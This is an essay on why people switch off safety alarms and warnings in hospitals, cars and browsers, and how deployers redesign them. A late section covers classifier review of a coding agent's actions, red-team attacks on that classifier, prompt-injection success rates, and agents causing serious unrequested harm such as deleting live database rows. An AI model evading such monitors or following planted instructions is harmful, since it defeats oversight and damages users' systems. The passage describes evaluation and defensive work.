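In January 2010, an 89-year-old man died at Massachusetts General Hospital while connected to a heart monitor. According to the hospital's own account, given in *Did you hear an alarm?* (Bryan, Hopkins and Holden, 2012), the alarm for life-threatening heart rhythms was off at the central station, and the volume on the bedside monitor was off too. The alarms had been working two days earlier.

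The hospital could not determine who had turned the alarms off or when, so its description of the change as inadvertent is a reasonable guess. The monitoring system was only eight months old, and staff believed that it would always sound for a lethal rhythm because they did not know that anyone could switch this alarm off. The nurses did not notice a message on the screens showing that it was off.

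The monitor did sound a less urgent alarm, two beeps at a lower pitch, first for low oxygen and then for a slow heartbeat. The Boston Globe's *Alarm fatigue linked to patient's death at Massachusetts General Hospital* (2010) reported federal investigators' findings that ten nurses on duty could not recall hearing the beeps or seeing the messages on hallway signs during the 20 minutes in which the patient's heart slowed and stopped, and that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. These findings explain the lack of response to the beeps but leave open why the more urgent alarm was off.

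The hospital then removed the option to turn off the lethal-rhythm alarm and checked its more than 1,100 monitoring devices. If the alarm had been on in all the other devices, an inspection that morning would have found it on in 99.9% of them, and few managers would have worried about the rest. By contrast, nurses on wards like those in San Francisco, where almost nine in ten of the alarms that researchers checked were false, could silence thousands of alarms without harming anyone. Turning off one alarm can matter more than silencing all of those if the patient's heart is about to stop.

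### The test car in Tempe

Deployers switch safeguards off too, and their decisions can affect every vehicle they run. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo, had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber had set both to switch off whenever its experimental self-driving system was in control.

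The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but it never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, avoiding one would have taken harder braking than Uber's design allowed. Uber relied on the human operator to step in at that point but did not design the system to alert her. The operator had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

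Uber disabled emergency braking while its car was under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", according to preliminary findings reported by the Los Angeles Times (2018). Drivers who dislike sudden tugs on the steering wheel have a similar complaint. The concern had merit, since a test car that brakes hard for no reason is unpleasant and can cause a rear-end crash. But pedestrians were the most exposed to the risk of too little braking, and they had no say in the decision.

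The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. It also found that deactivating Volvo's systems without fully replacing them had removed a layer of protection. The Daily Beast's *Uber Turned Off Braking System in Fatal 2018 Autonomous Driving Test* reported that investigators thought the Volvo's own braking would probably have prevented the death. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's systems available during automated driving.

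Losing one safeguard can multiply the number of collisions even if the other works as well as before. Suppose automatic braking fails to prevent 20% of collisions with pedestrians, and an attentive operator fails to prevent 5%. If the two fail independently, only 1% of collisions still happen with both in place, compared with 5% without the braking. The real increase could be larger, because people who supervise a machine that usually works tend to stop watching it. The NTSB called the operator's long distraction in the crash it investigated a typical effect of this complacency.

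Uber turned off the Volvo's automatic braking for all automated driving. Inspections of drivers' settings, like those at American dealerships, would not have revealed this, because no driver had pressed a button.

### What a single case can establish

In all three accidents, something else could still have prevented the harm after the safeguard was off. The bridge had gas alarms, the nurses had the two-beep alarm and Uber had its operator. This suggests that a deployer who finds a safeguard off should ask what protection remains and how well it works when people are tired or distracted, which the switch-off rate does not measure.

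Investigations are much weaker evidence of how dangerous it is to switch something off. If the Deepwater Horizon's shutdown system had been in bypass for five years, the rig had run that way for about 1,800 days before the explosion. Each uneventful day would have made the bypass seem harmless to the crew. The investigators were studying the day of the explosion and had good reason to see the bypass as reckless. Neither group could work out the risk from what it had seen.

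The same problem affects hospital cases. Massachusetts Nurses Association (2011) describes a patient at MetroWest Medical Center whose monitor cables slipped off his chest. Someone silenced the resulting alarm without reattaching the cables, and a nurse found him without a pulse nearly three hours after they had slipped off. State investigators examined the silenced alarm because of what happened to the patient. If his heart had kept beating, the same mistake would probably not have been investigated.

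To estimate the risk of switching off a safeguard, investigators have to compare accidents with ordinary use. Suppose they find that a safeguard was off in nine out of ten accidents. If it is also off on nine out of ten ordinary days, the accidents are no evidence that switching it off is dangerous. If it is off on only one ordinary day in ten, accidents are 81 times as frequent per day when it is off. Even then, the days when people switch it off may be riskier for other reasons, such as bad weather or a rushed schedule.

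### California's disengagement reports

In 2014, California began requiring yearly reports of disengagements, or takeovers from the machine. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) counts more than nine million test miles in the year to November 2025. The disengagement reports cover only public roads in California, so they leave out simulation and private test tracks. They also leave out any system below "Level 3", the industry's term for when a person no longer has to supervise the car constantly while it drives itself.

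The campaign group Consumer Watchdog used the reports to compare three companies in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Chance cannot explain these gaps. With only 20 disengagements, Zoox's figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 39,000 to 99,000 miles, but even the bottom of that range is twice Waymo's. However, the companies may have tested on different roads, or told their drivers to take over at different points. A company's test figures may also cover harder driving if it has moved its most proven routes into commercial service, where it does not have to report disengagements.

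Comparing a company with its own past is only slightly more reliable, because testing programmes change. California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) shows that total test mileage in the state fell from over nine million miles to about 4.5 million in the year to November 2024, then doubled.

### Better figures from the same cars

The reporting rules gave companies several ways to improve their results without making their cars safer. The easiest was to change where they drove. Suppose a car has one disengagement every 1,000 miles in the city and one every 10,000 on the motorway. A company that drives 100,000 miles on each will report 110 disengagements, or one every 1,818 miles. If it moves 80,000 of its city miles to the motorway the next year and keeps the same software, it will report 38, or one every 5,263 miles, nearly three times the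 earlier figure.

A company could also practise difficult manoeuvres on a private track or in another state, and return to testing in California once the cars could perform them. That may be sensible engineering, but the reported figure would still make the technology look better than it is. A more dangerous method would be to tell test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would reduce the number of disengagements by making the human safeguard act less often. The rules make these methods possible, but that is not evidence that any company has used them.

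Some companies barely appear in the figures. *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles* (Goytia, 2026) reports that Tesla recorded no autonomous test miles in California for the sixth year in a row. A company with no test miles has no disengagements to report, but that does not show how often people take over from the driver assistance in its ordinary cars.

California proposed new rules in April 2025. Companies, which had an interest in reporting less, asked the state to count system failures instead of disengagements. The California DMV accepted their argument in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, which explains a revised draft from December.

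Under the California DMV's final rules of April 2026, companies must file monthly reports of system failures, immobilised cars, hard braking and test miles, after a 120-day phase-in. For each system failure, they must give the time and place and explain the cause in plain language. The DMV also lets police issue notices when a self-driving car breaks traffic law.

Companies can still influence some of these figures, because their staff decide whether a driver took over because of a malfunction or only as a precaution. Hard braking leaves less room for judgement because the car can measure it, but a company could reduce the count by making its cars brake less readily. Uber had already restricted emergency braking to make driving smoother.

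Under the California DMV's new threshold, a regulator who looked only at hard braking could miss a fatal crash. The DMV counts braking only if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second, with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more. It chose this threshold partly to avoid counting harmless manoeuvres. Uber's car slowed from 45 mph to 39 mph before hitting Herzberg, a reduction of only 2.7 metres per second, so its slowing would not have counted.

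The crash would have appeared in the collision reports, which California also requires. Companies have less control over collisions and police notices than over their own descriptions of why a driver took over. A fall in hard braking is therefore more convincing if collisions and traffic violations per mile fall too.

### What Europe asks of carmakers

Article 4 of the European Commission's regulation requires carmakers to report how drivers use speed assistance. Under this article, the detected speed limit is "overridden" when a driver exceeds it, even if the driver has done nothing to the system. National authorities combine the carmakers' figures and send them to the Commission. The first set was due on 7 July 2024, with more to follow at least every six months for two years.

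The Commission wanted the figures to assess, by the end of 2025, how well the permitted kinds of system work. Carmakers can choose from a delayed sound, a delayed vibration, physical feedback such as a pedal that pushes back, and automatic speed control.

*Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published* (2021), from the campaign group ETSC, argues that audible warnings annoy drivers, who are then more likely to switch them off. ETSC preferred systems that cut engine power at the speed limit, which it said could reduce road deaths by 20%. It blamed car industry pressure for the decision to allow a basic system that only sounds a warning, for at most five seconds.

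Before the Commission adopted the rules, ETSC and several other groups wrote to national governments about the draft in *Concerns regarding delegated acts on Event Data Recorders (EDR)* (2021). Oliver Carsten, one of the researchers behind the British speed-limiter trials, also signed the letter. The signatories feared that carmakers could combine the figures for all the warnings and report only speed control separately. Suppose 900,000 cars use a sound that is off for half of their driving time, and 100,000 similar cars use pedal feedback that is off for 10%. The combined figure is 46%, which would make warnings in general look unpopular and hide the fact that drivers leave the pedal feedback on most of the time.

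They also asked the Commission to publish the figures within a month of receiving them, so that outsiders could compare the systems. Researchers could then have checked whether the Commission's conclusions followed from the data, and campaigners would have had evidence if a poor system remained legal.

The adopted text only partly met the request for separate figures. Carmakers must report the time or distance driven with the system on and off separately for each of the four kinds of system, but they need not do so for driving over the limit or the average time before drivers switch the system off. Article 4 also does not require the figures to be published, so outsiders can see them only if the Commission or the national authorities choose to release them.

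The missing breakdown of speeding matters because the system that drivers switch off least may also reduce speeding the least. Suppose drivers keep a brief warning sound on for 90% of their driving but exceed the speed limit for 20% of the total. They keep automatic speed control on for only 70% of their driving but exceed the limit for 8% of the total. A regulator who could compare only the time switched off would favour the sound, and a carmaker could improve its figure by making its warning quieter.

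Because of how carmakers collect the data, even accurate reports could understate how often customers switch the systems off. The regulation lets carmakers use test fleets or customers who agree to share information. An employee testing a car may leave the speed warning on because doing so is part of the job, and a customer who often speeds may be less willing to share driving data.

Combining carmakers' figures reduces the incentive to manipulate them, because no company is named alongside a bad result. California's reports named each company, so campaigners could rank them and each company had a reason to want a better number. But if one European carmaker's warnings are so irritating that most of its customers switch them off, readers can't identify that carmaker from the combined figure.

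## What happened when the alarm, the default or the off switch was changed

European regulators asked carmakers for figures on speed assistance to judge which designs work. Some deployers have learned more by changing a safeguard and recording what people did next. They found that a new design can nearly double the share of people who heed a warning. Few of these studies measured whether the change made anyone safer, and in one, a change that did very well on the study's own measure delayed treatment that patients needed.

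### Turning off the least important alarms

Boston Medical Center turned off many low-level monitor alarms that did not need an immediate response. Fox News' *Boston hospital works to eliminate alarm fatigue* reports that alarms on a 24-bed cardiac unit fell from an average of 88,000 a week to 10,000, or from about 520 a day per bed to about 60. James Piepenbrink, the hospital's director of clinical engineering, said in PatientCareLink's *Boston Medical Center Tackles Alarm Fatigue and Noise* that staff responded more to the remaining alarms because all of them were actionable.

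The hospital then made the same changes in all its medical and surgical units, where alarms fell from one million a week to 400,000. This 60% cut was much smaller than the 89% cut on the cardiac unit, perhaps because other units had fewer low-level alarms to remove. Staff on the cardiac unit all agreed that care had become safer. They may be right, but emergencies on a single unit are too rare for staff to notice a small change in how many they miss.

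Results were less encouraging in an intensive care unit that changed its default alarm settings and trained its nurses. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* reports that the new settings cut the targeted alarms by 24%, but that nurses' attitudes to alarms and their alarm fatigue did not improve. Some alarms that the new defaults had turned off still sounded because nurses had turned them back on for particular patients. Alarms for frequent premature heartbeats rose by 65% because the project had deliberately tightened their limit.

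The size of the cut in false alarms may explain why the two hospitals had such different experiences. If 10 out of 100 alarms are real, removing 24 false ones raises the share that are real from 10% to 13%, which a nurse would hardly notice. Removing 89 false ones raises it to 91%. In the chemical plant experiments by Manzey and colleagues, a difference that large took people from ignoring most alarms to responding to nearly all of them. Nobody knows whether the share of real alarms in Boston rose that much, but removing a quarter of a hospital's false alarms would probably bring less than a quarter of the benefit of removing them all.

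### Ranking drug alerts by severity

A hospital can also keep its alerts but change how it displays them based on the severity of the danger, which is called tiering. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared 71,350 alerts logged over a year at two academic medical centres. Both centres used the same service to check for drug interactions, but only one tiered its alerts.

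| Alerts | Accepted with tiers | Accepted without tiers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29% | 10% |
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

The 100% acceptance rate for the most severe alerts is weak evidence of how doctors respond to alerts, because the tiered hospital used hard stops for them. The moderately severe alerts are a better test, and doctors accepted almost three times as many of them at the tiered hospital. These alerts must also have made up most of the total, since the overall acceptance rates are the same as theirs.

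The two hospitals may have differed in other ways, such as their patients or how they trained their doctors. Paterno and colleagues measured only compliance. To find out whether tiering improved decisions, reviewers would have to check samples of accepted and overridden alerts at both hospitals.

Hospitals that sort alerts into tiers can show the least severe ones passively, as a note on the screen that doesn't interrupt the doctor. According to *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, every study it found of passive alerts had positive results, but none was a randomised trial, whereas alerts that interrupt do have support from randomised trials. A hospital that makes an alert passive will probably reduce its override rate, since there is nothing left to click, but it may also lose some of the alert's protection.

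### Redesigning a browser warning

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analyzed data on more than 25 million warnings shown in Firefox and Chrome during normal browsing. When a website could not prove its identity, Firefox users clicked through 33.0% of the warnings and Chrome users 70.2%.

Some of this gap arose because Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who turns back from one site and visits another nine times. This person would click through one of two warnings in Firefox, a rate of 50%, and nine of ten in Chrome, a rate of 90%.

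Chrome also didn't let people click through to some important sites when their certificates failed. These blocks made up 20% of its certificate warnings, compared with 1% in Firefox. If nobody would have clicked through them, they account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap between the browsers' click-through rates. The stricter policy made Chrome's users look more careless because it removed the cases in which they were most likely to heed the warning.

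The number of clicks needed to get past a warning seems to have mattered less. Firefox required three clicks for a certificate warning and Chrome only one, but 84% of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks also made the third. For warnings about malicious software and fake websites, Chrome required more clicks than Firefox, but Chrome users clicked through more often.

A later experiment put a version of Firefox's warning into Chrome. The share of certificate warnings that Chrome users heeded rose from about 30% to 44%, so the design accounted for only part of the gap. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues then tried a more thorough redesign in *Improving SSL Warnings*. They replaced the technical text with a short, plain warning that attackers might be trying to steal the user's information. They also made the button for turning back bright blue and hid the link for proceeding behind the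 word "Advanced".

For a month in 2014, the researchers randomly assigned users of Chrome's test versions to one of four warnings to separate the effect of the wording from that of the design.

| Text | Design | Warnings heeded |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new text made almost no difference, but the new design nearly doubled the proportion of warnings that people heeded. Google then released the grey version to everyone. Among ordinary users who shared their data, the proportion heeded rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty can't explain the whole improvement.

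People obeyed the new warning more but didn't understand it much better. A separate survey asked whether ignoring the warning might let a hacker read their email or put malicious software on their computer. The first answer is correct, and 49.2% of those who saw the new text chose it, compared with 37.7% of those who saw the old text, while guessing would be right half the time. Felt and colleagues had wanted users to understand the warning and regarded obedience as second best.

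Obeying warnings is much less useful when most of them are false. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 warnings point to a real attack, and the redesign makes people 27 percentage points more likely to turn back from each one. It would keep 27 more people away from an attack and about 27,000 more away from a harmless website. That may still be worthwhile if the attacks are serious, but the 62% doesn't show that it is. The researchers could not distinguish real attacks from false alarms in the browser's records, so they don't know whether people became better at avoiding real attacks.

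Some users may also have missed the hidden link and opened the site in another browser. Chrome would have recorded them as turning back, although they had taken the risk anyway. Felt and colleagues watched the help pages for complaints from people who couldn't find the link and saw none, but users who had switched browsers would have had little reason to complain.

### Blocking a dangerous prescription

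The Chrome redesign made it harder to proceed but left the choice with the user. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial that nearly removed that choice. The software at two Philadelphia hospitals blocked orders that would combine warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with a common antibiotic that makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed. Clinicians who still wanted both drugs had to phone the pharmacy unless they entered on the screen that they were preventing a particular type of pneumonia, which they did for seven alerts.

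The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians to this nearly hard stop or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned to warn them. They counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Responses were successful for 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 orders in the other group that would have triggered one. The alert worked best in its first three months and became steadily less effective after that, but it still outperformed the usual practice when the trial ended.

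The 194 alerts concerned only 52 patients, and four of them missed needed treatment or received it late. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others received their warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. A review of their records found no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board considered the four cases serious enough to stop the trial early. Penn Medicine reports that the board had at first rejected the study because it thought the alert would so obviously work that denying it to half the clinicians would be unethical.

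The trial's main measure could not have revealed this problem. When a doctor gave up on a drug the patient urgently needed, that counted as a success because no new order arrived within ten minutes. The researchers found the delays only because they also checked monthly for harm caused by the alert. They did not establish how many cases of bleeding the alert prevented, so it might still have done more good than harm.

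Requiring a phone call doesn't always change so many decisions. At the Japanese hospital in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, doctors who had to ask a pharmacist for a password still overrode about two-thirds of the alerts. The Japanese and Philadelphia hospitals blocked different drugs and counted responses differently, but both results suggest that doctors often had reasons the software did not account for. At the Philadelphia hospitals, about 300 patients a year were still receiving both drugs after the trial, sometimes for good reason.

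Brian Strom, who led the trial, came to favour hard stops only in rare cases. In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, he said they "should be used extremely judiciously", and gave the example of blocking isotretinoin for a pregnant woman. The drug can cause birth defects, so a doctor would hardly ever be right to override the block.

### Cars that would not start

American regulators had tried to force drivers to wear seat belts three decades earlier. Most new cars of the 1974 model year had an interlock that prevented the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. A heavy bag of groceries on the passenger seat could also keep the car from starting. Many owners defeated the system by disconnecting it or by fastening the belt and sitting on it. An inspector who checked only whether the belt was fastened could have counted the drivers sitting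 on theirs as protected.

In October 1974, Congress ended the interlock requirement and barred regulators from reinstating it or requiring a seat-belt buzzer that lasted longer than eight seconds. Public anger at the interlock therefore also deprived regulators of a milder safeguard, the longer buzzer. A deployer who considers only the crashes that a lock would prevent may overlook this risk.

A 2024 US rule on automatic emergency braking again limited drivers' choice. It barred carmakers from fitting a control whose only purpose was to turn the braking off, except in police vehicles. This may cause less trouble than the interlock did, because the interlock required drivers to do something on every trip, while emergency braking acts only when a crash seems imminent. But if it often braked for no reason, drivers without an off switch would have to put up with it or find another way to disable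 it.

### Switches that turn themselves back on

European Union law gives drivers more freedom, but the systems they switch off come back on at the next start. *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) applies this reset to emergency braking, lane-keeping and speed assistance, and lets drivers switch off emergency braking and lane-keeping only one at a time. Drivers must also be able to mute the warning sounds easily without losing emergency braking or any other function.

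A reset mainly helps people who switched the system off because of a passing annoyance. Suppose 100 drivers each make 500 trips a year. Twenty switch lane-keeping off in annoyance on the first trip but would be happy to have it on for later trips. Ten never want it. If the setting persists and nobody changes it back, the system is off on 15,000 of the 50,000 trips, or 30%. With a reset before each trip, it is off on about 5,000, or 10%. The ten drivers who never want it get no extra protection and have to switch it off 500 times a year.

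This example assumes that the determined drivers don't change their behaviour. Some may get tired of pressing buttons and leave the system on, which would increase coverage. Others may begin to switch it off out of habit at every start, including on icy mornings when they would have wanted it on. A carmaker could tell these groups apart by counting how many drivers switch the system off on nearly every trip. If most do, the reset does little except annoy them, and the carmaker should look at the system itself.

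### Rating cars on how annoying they are

Resets and menus make people keep a system they may still dislike. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has instead started to reward carmakers for systems that irritate drivers less. It announced that from 2026 it would evaluate driver assistance in real driving as well as on the test track, in response to complaints about annoying warnings and intrusive interventions (Euro NCAP, 2025). How smoothly lane support works in everyday driving now counts towards the score.

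Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) requires a separate road test for speed-limit recognition, on a route of at least 2,000 km through three to five countries, with at least a tenth of it at night. A car can earn two points for showing the right limit over enough of the distance and another two for responding correctly to enough individual events, such as a change in the limit. It must normally show a new limit within two seconds of the change. Thatcham Research's tests showed that a car can do well on distance and still be wrong at a quarter of the changes.

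These four points are a small part of the 40 available for vehicle assistance. At least 60% of the driving in each country is on motorways or similar roads, and only 5% to 10% is in towns, where limits tend to change more often. A system could therefore score well even if it annoys drivers in towns.

The protocol also discourages easy off switches. Any function it requires to be on by default must be on at the start of every journey, and drivers must not be able to turn it off with one brief push of a button. So if more European drivers leave lane-keeping on in a few years, the increase will be as hard to interpret as the effect of menus in the American dealership inspections.

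A carmaker could make lane-keeping feel smoother by having it intervene less, but it might then miss more dangers. Euro NCAP guards against this by testing crash avoidance separately, in a wider range of situations than before. Scoring both smoothness and crash avoidance is better than rewarding a low switch-off rate. It is too early to know whether drivers will keep the new systems on. Researchers could find out by comparing switch-off rates in car models that scored well and badly for smoothness but have the same kind of off switch.

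### Replacing the person who approves

The other changes in this section still relied on a person to respond to the warning. In August 2026, Anthropic went further and made automated review by a classifier the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code. In October, it announced that it would extend this default to new sessions in most of its Claude apps.

After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This stops the agent from getting stuck, but it also hands the decision to a person just when the classifier has repeatedly flagged danger. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did. Users who see a prompt only after several blocks may pay more attention than those testers, who saw prompts all the time, but nobody has published a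 test of this.

Anthropic supports the new default partly with evidence from real sessions in May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and the account holders had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the harm scale, overwriting a temporary file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

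Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those in which people approved actions manually contained harm of at least level 7 that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages describe only flagged sessions, so they depend on how many sessions of each kind the safety systems flagged. The table shows a hypothetical case where the systems flag three times as many of the automated sessions.

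| | Manual approval | Automated review |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Share of flagged sessions with serious harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Sessions with serious harm | 63 | 72 |

Automated review would then allow more serious harm overall, despite its much lower percentage. This happens whenever the systems flag automated sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, which they might do because automated sessions are longer. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. But longer sessions also get more work done, so comparing harm per task could favour automated review more than comparing harm per session.

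The users had also chosen how to work, because automated review was still optional in May and June, and this could distort the result. In an Anthropic article of customer stories, Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, uses automated review for most tasks but checks every step by hand when working on live infrastructure. Kai Zhou, at the self-driving company Nuro, goes back to manual approval when the agent reviews colleagues' code. If many people do this, the manual sessions will contain more of the work where a mistake can damage a live system. Serious harm would then be more common in those sessions even if people and the classifier were equally good at stopping it.

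The comparison could also be wrong in the other direction, because people who choose manual approval may be more careful than average. If so, automated review would look even better against typical users. A fairer test would randomly assign new users to one default or the other and count serious harm in all their sessions, flagged or not. Until then, the planted-command experiment is better evidence for the new default, because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands.

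Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the classifier with artificial examples of dangerous behaviour. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of attacks, down from 12%. The final test included attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the classifier had not merely learned to recognise particular examples.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which someone plants text on a web page or in a file to take control of the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's models with automated review. But only 0.09% succeeded when Anthropic's latest models ran without any permission checks, so the models themselves resisted almost all of the attacks. The results for OpenAI's Codex are better evidence that automated review helps. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with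 an automated reviewer, a reduction of about 70%. Anthropic paid for this test, and OpenAI has since released a newer version of its reviewer.

### Choosing a response

A deployer whose users switch off a safeguard should first find out which users do it, where, and after which alarms. The logs can often narrow this down. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* reports that a team at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupt staff and found that eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

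One of the eleven alerts warned staff when a patient's isolation did not match their infection. Overrides of this alert rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site. Technical staff found no fault in the software, but interviews explained the rise. The clinic had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, which changed the precautions patients needed. The alert also went to bedside nurses, many of them new to the job, who felt that checking infection control was not their responsibility. The team recommended showing the alert silently to infection-control staff instead.

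A list of the most overridden alerts is only a starting point for deciding which to remove. Another alert near the top concerned suicidal thoughts, and staff took no action on 98% of the roughly 141,000 times it appeared. It may well have appeared at the wrong time or to the wrong people. But the kidney alerts described earlier show that doctors can be wrong most of the time when they override an alert, so someone should check a sample of cases before the hospital removes this one.

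Carmakers and regulators may also soon have better data. The same European Union regulation requires new cars to have a recorder that stores the state of every safety system around the time of a collision, and drivers can't turn it off. Researchers could then compare crashes with ordinary driving, a comparison missing from accident investigations, though the recorders won't capture crashes that the safety systems prevent.

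The next step is to reduce false alarms, because every later measure works better when people have less reason to avoid the safeguard. The Boston and Chrome results suggest that a large change can alter what people do, while the intensive care unit's 24% reduction shows that a modest one may not. The deployer should test whether the repaired safeguard still catches dangers before offering it again to people who switched off the old version.

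Some people will still want to turn a safeguard off, and the deployer can limit how much they turn off and for how long. A driver can mute a chime but keep the braking, and a nurse can pause alarms for one minute instead of three. Claude Code similarly limits the broad rules that let an agent run almost any command. It ignores these rules during automated review, so they no longer remove every check, but it leaves them in the user's settings file and applies them again if the user changes mode.

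While a safeguard is off, the deployer should provide other protection. Uber did not do this when it disabled the Volvo's emergency braking and relied on one distracted operator. At Nuro, engineers who let the agent work without prompts also completely block the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and its contents. Gusto sends the agent's connections to other tools through a separate system that inspects them. Such layers are useful only if they don't fail for the same reason, so a second prompt adds very little when the person has stopped reading prompts.

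Locking the safeguard on should come last, and only where other people bear the harm and the safeguard is rarely wrong. The hypothetical hospital alerts show why the safeguard's errors matter. Making the allergy alert impossible to override would prevent 36 wrong overrides but block 864 correct prescriptions, so it would be worthwhile only if a wrong override did more than 24 times as much harm as blocking a correct prescription. Doing the same with the kidney alert would prevent 630 wrong overrides and block 270 correct prescriptions, so it would be worthwhile even if a wrong override did only half as much harm as a wrongful block.

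Even for the kidney alert, the hospital would need to let a second person approve exceptions quickly, and to check regularly for delayed treatment, as the Philadelphia researchers did. It should try milder changes first, since better explanations in the software might lead doctors to accept more of the alerts.

### The objection from autonomy

Many people object to locks, and even to resets, because they think adults should decide for themselves which risks to take. A driver who has used a car for years on the same narrow lanes may know better than its designers when lane-keeping helps. Treating everyone who switches it off as careless insults those who have thought about it. In practice, people who feel controlled by a machine may also disable it or elect politicians who will get rid of it, as the seat-belt interlock showed.

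The argument from autonomy is strongest when the user bears the whole risk. It is much weaker when the harm falls on others, such as pedestrians or patients, who have not agreed to the risk, because respect for autonomy has to include their choices too. By this standard, seat belts were a poor candidate for an interlock, because a belt mostly protects the person who wears it.

The reply justifies limiting the user's choice, but it doesn't show that the deployer will choose the right limits. A doctor may know something about the patient that the software doesn't, and a wrongful block can harm that patient. A company may also lock a safeguard on because it fears blame for a missed danger, and say that it is protecting the public, while its users lose time to false alarms it hasn't fixed. If it wants to remove the off switch for other people's sake, it should publish how often the safeguard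 is wrong and let an outsider check.
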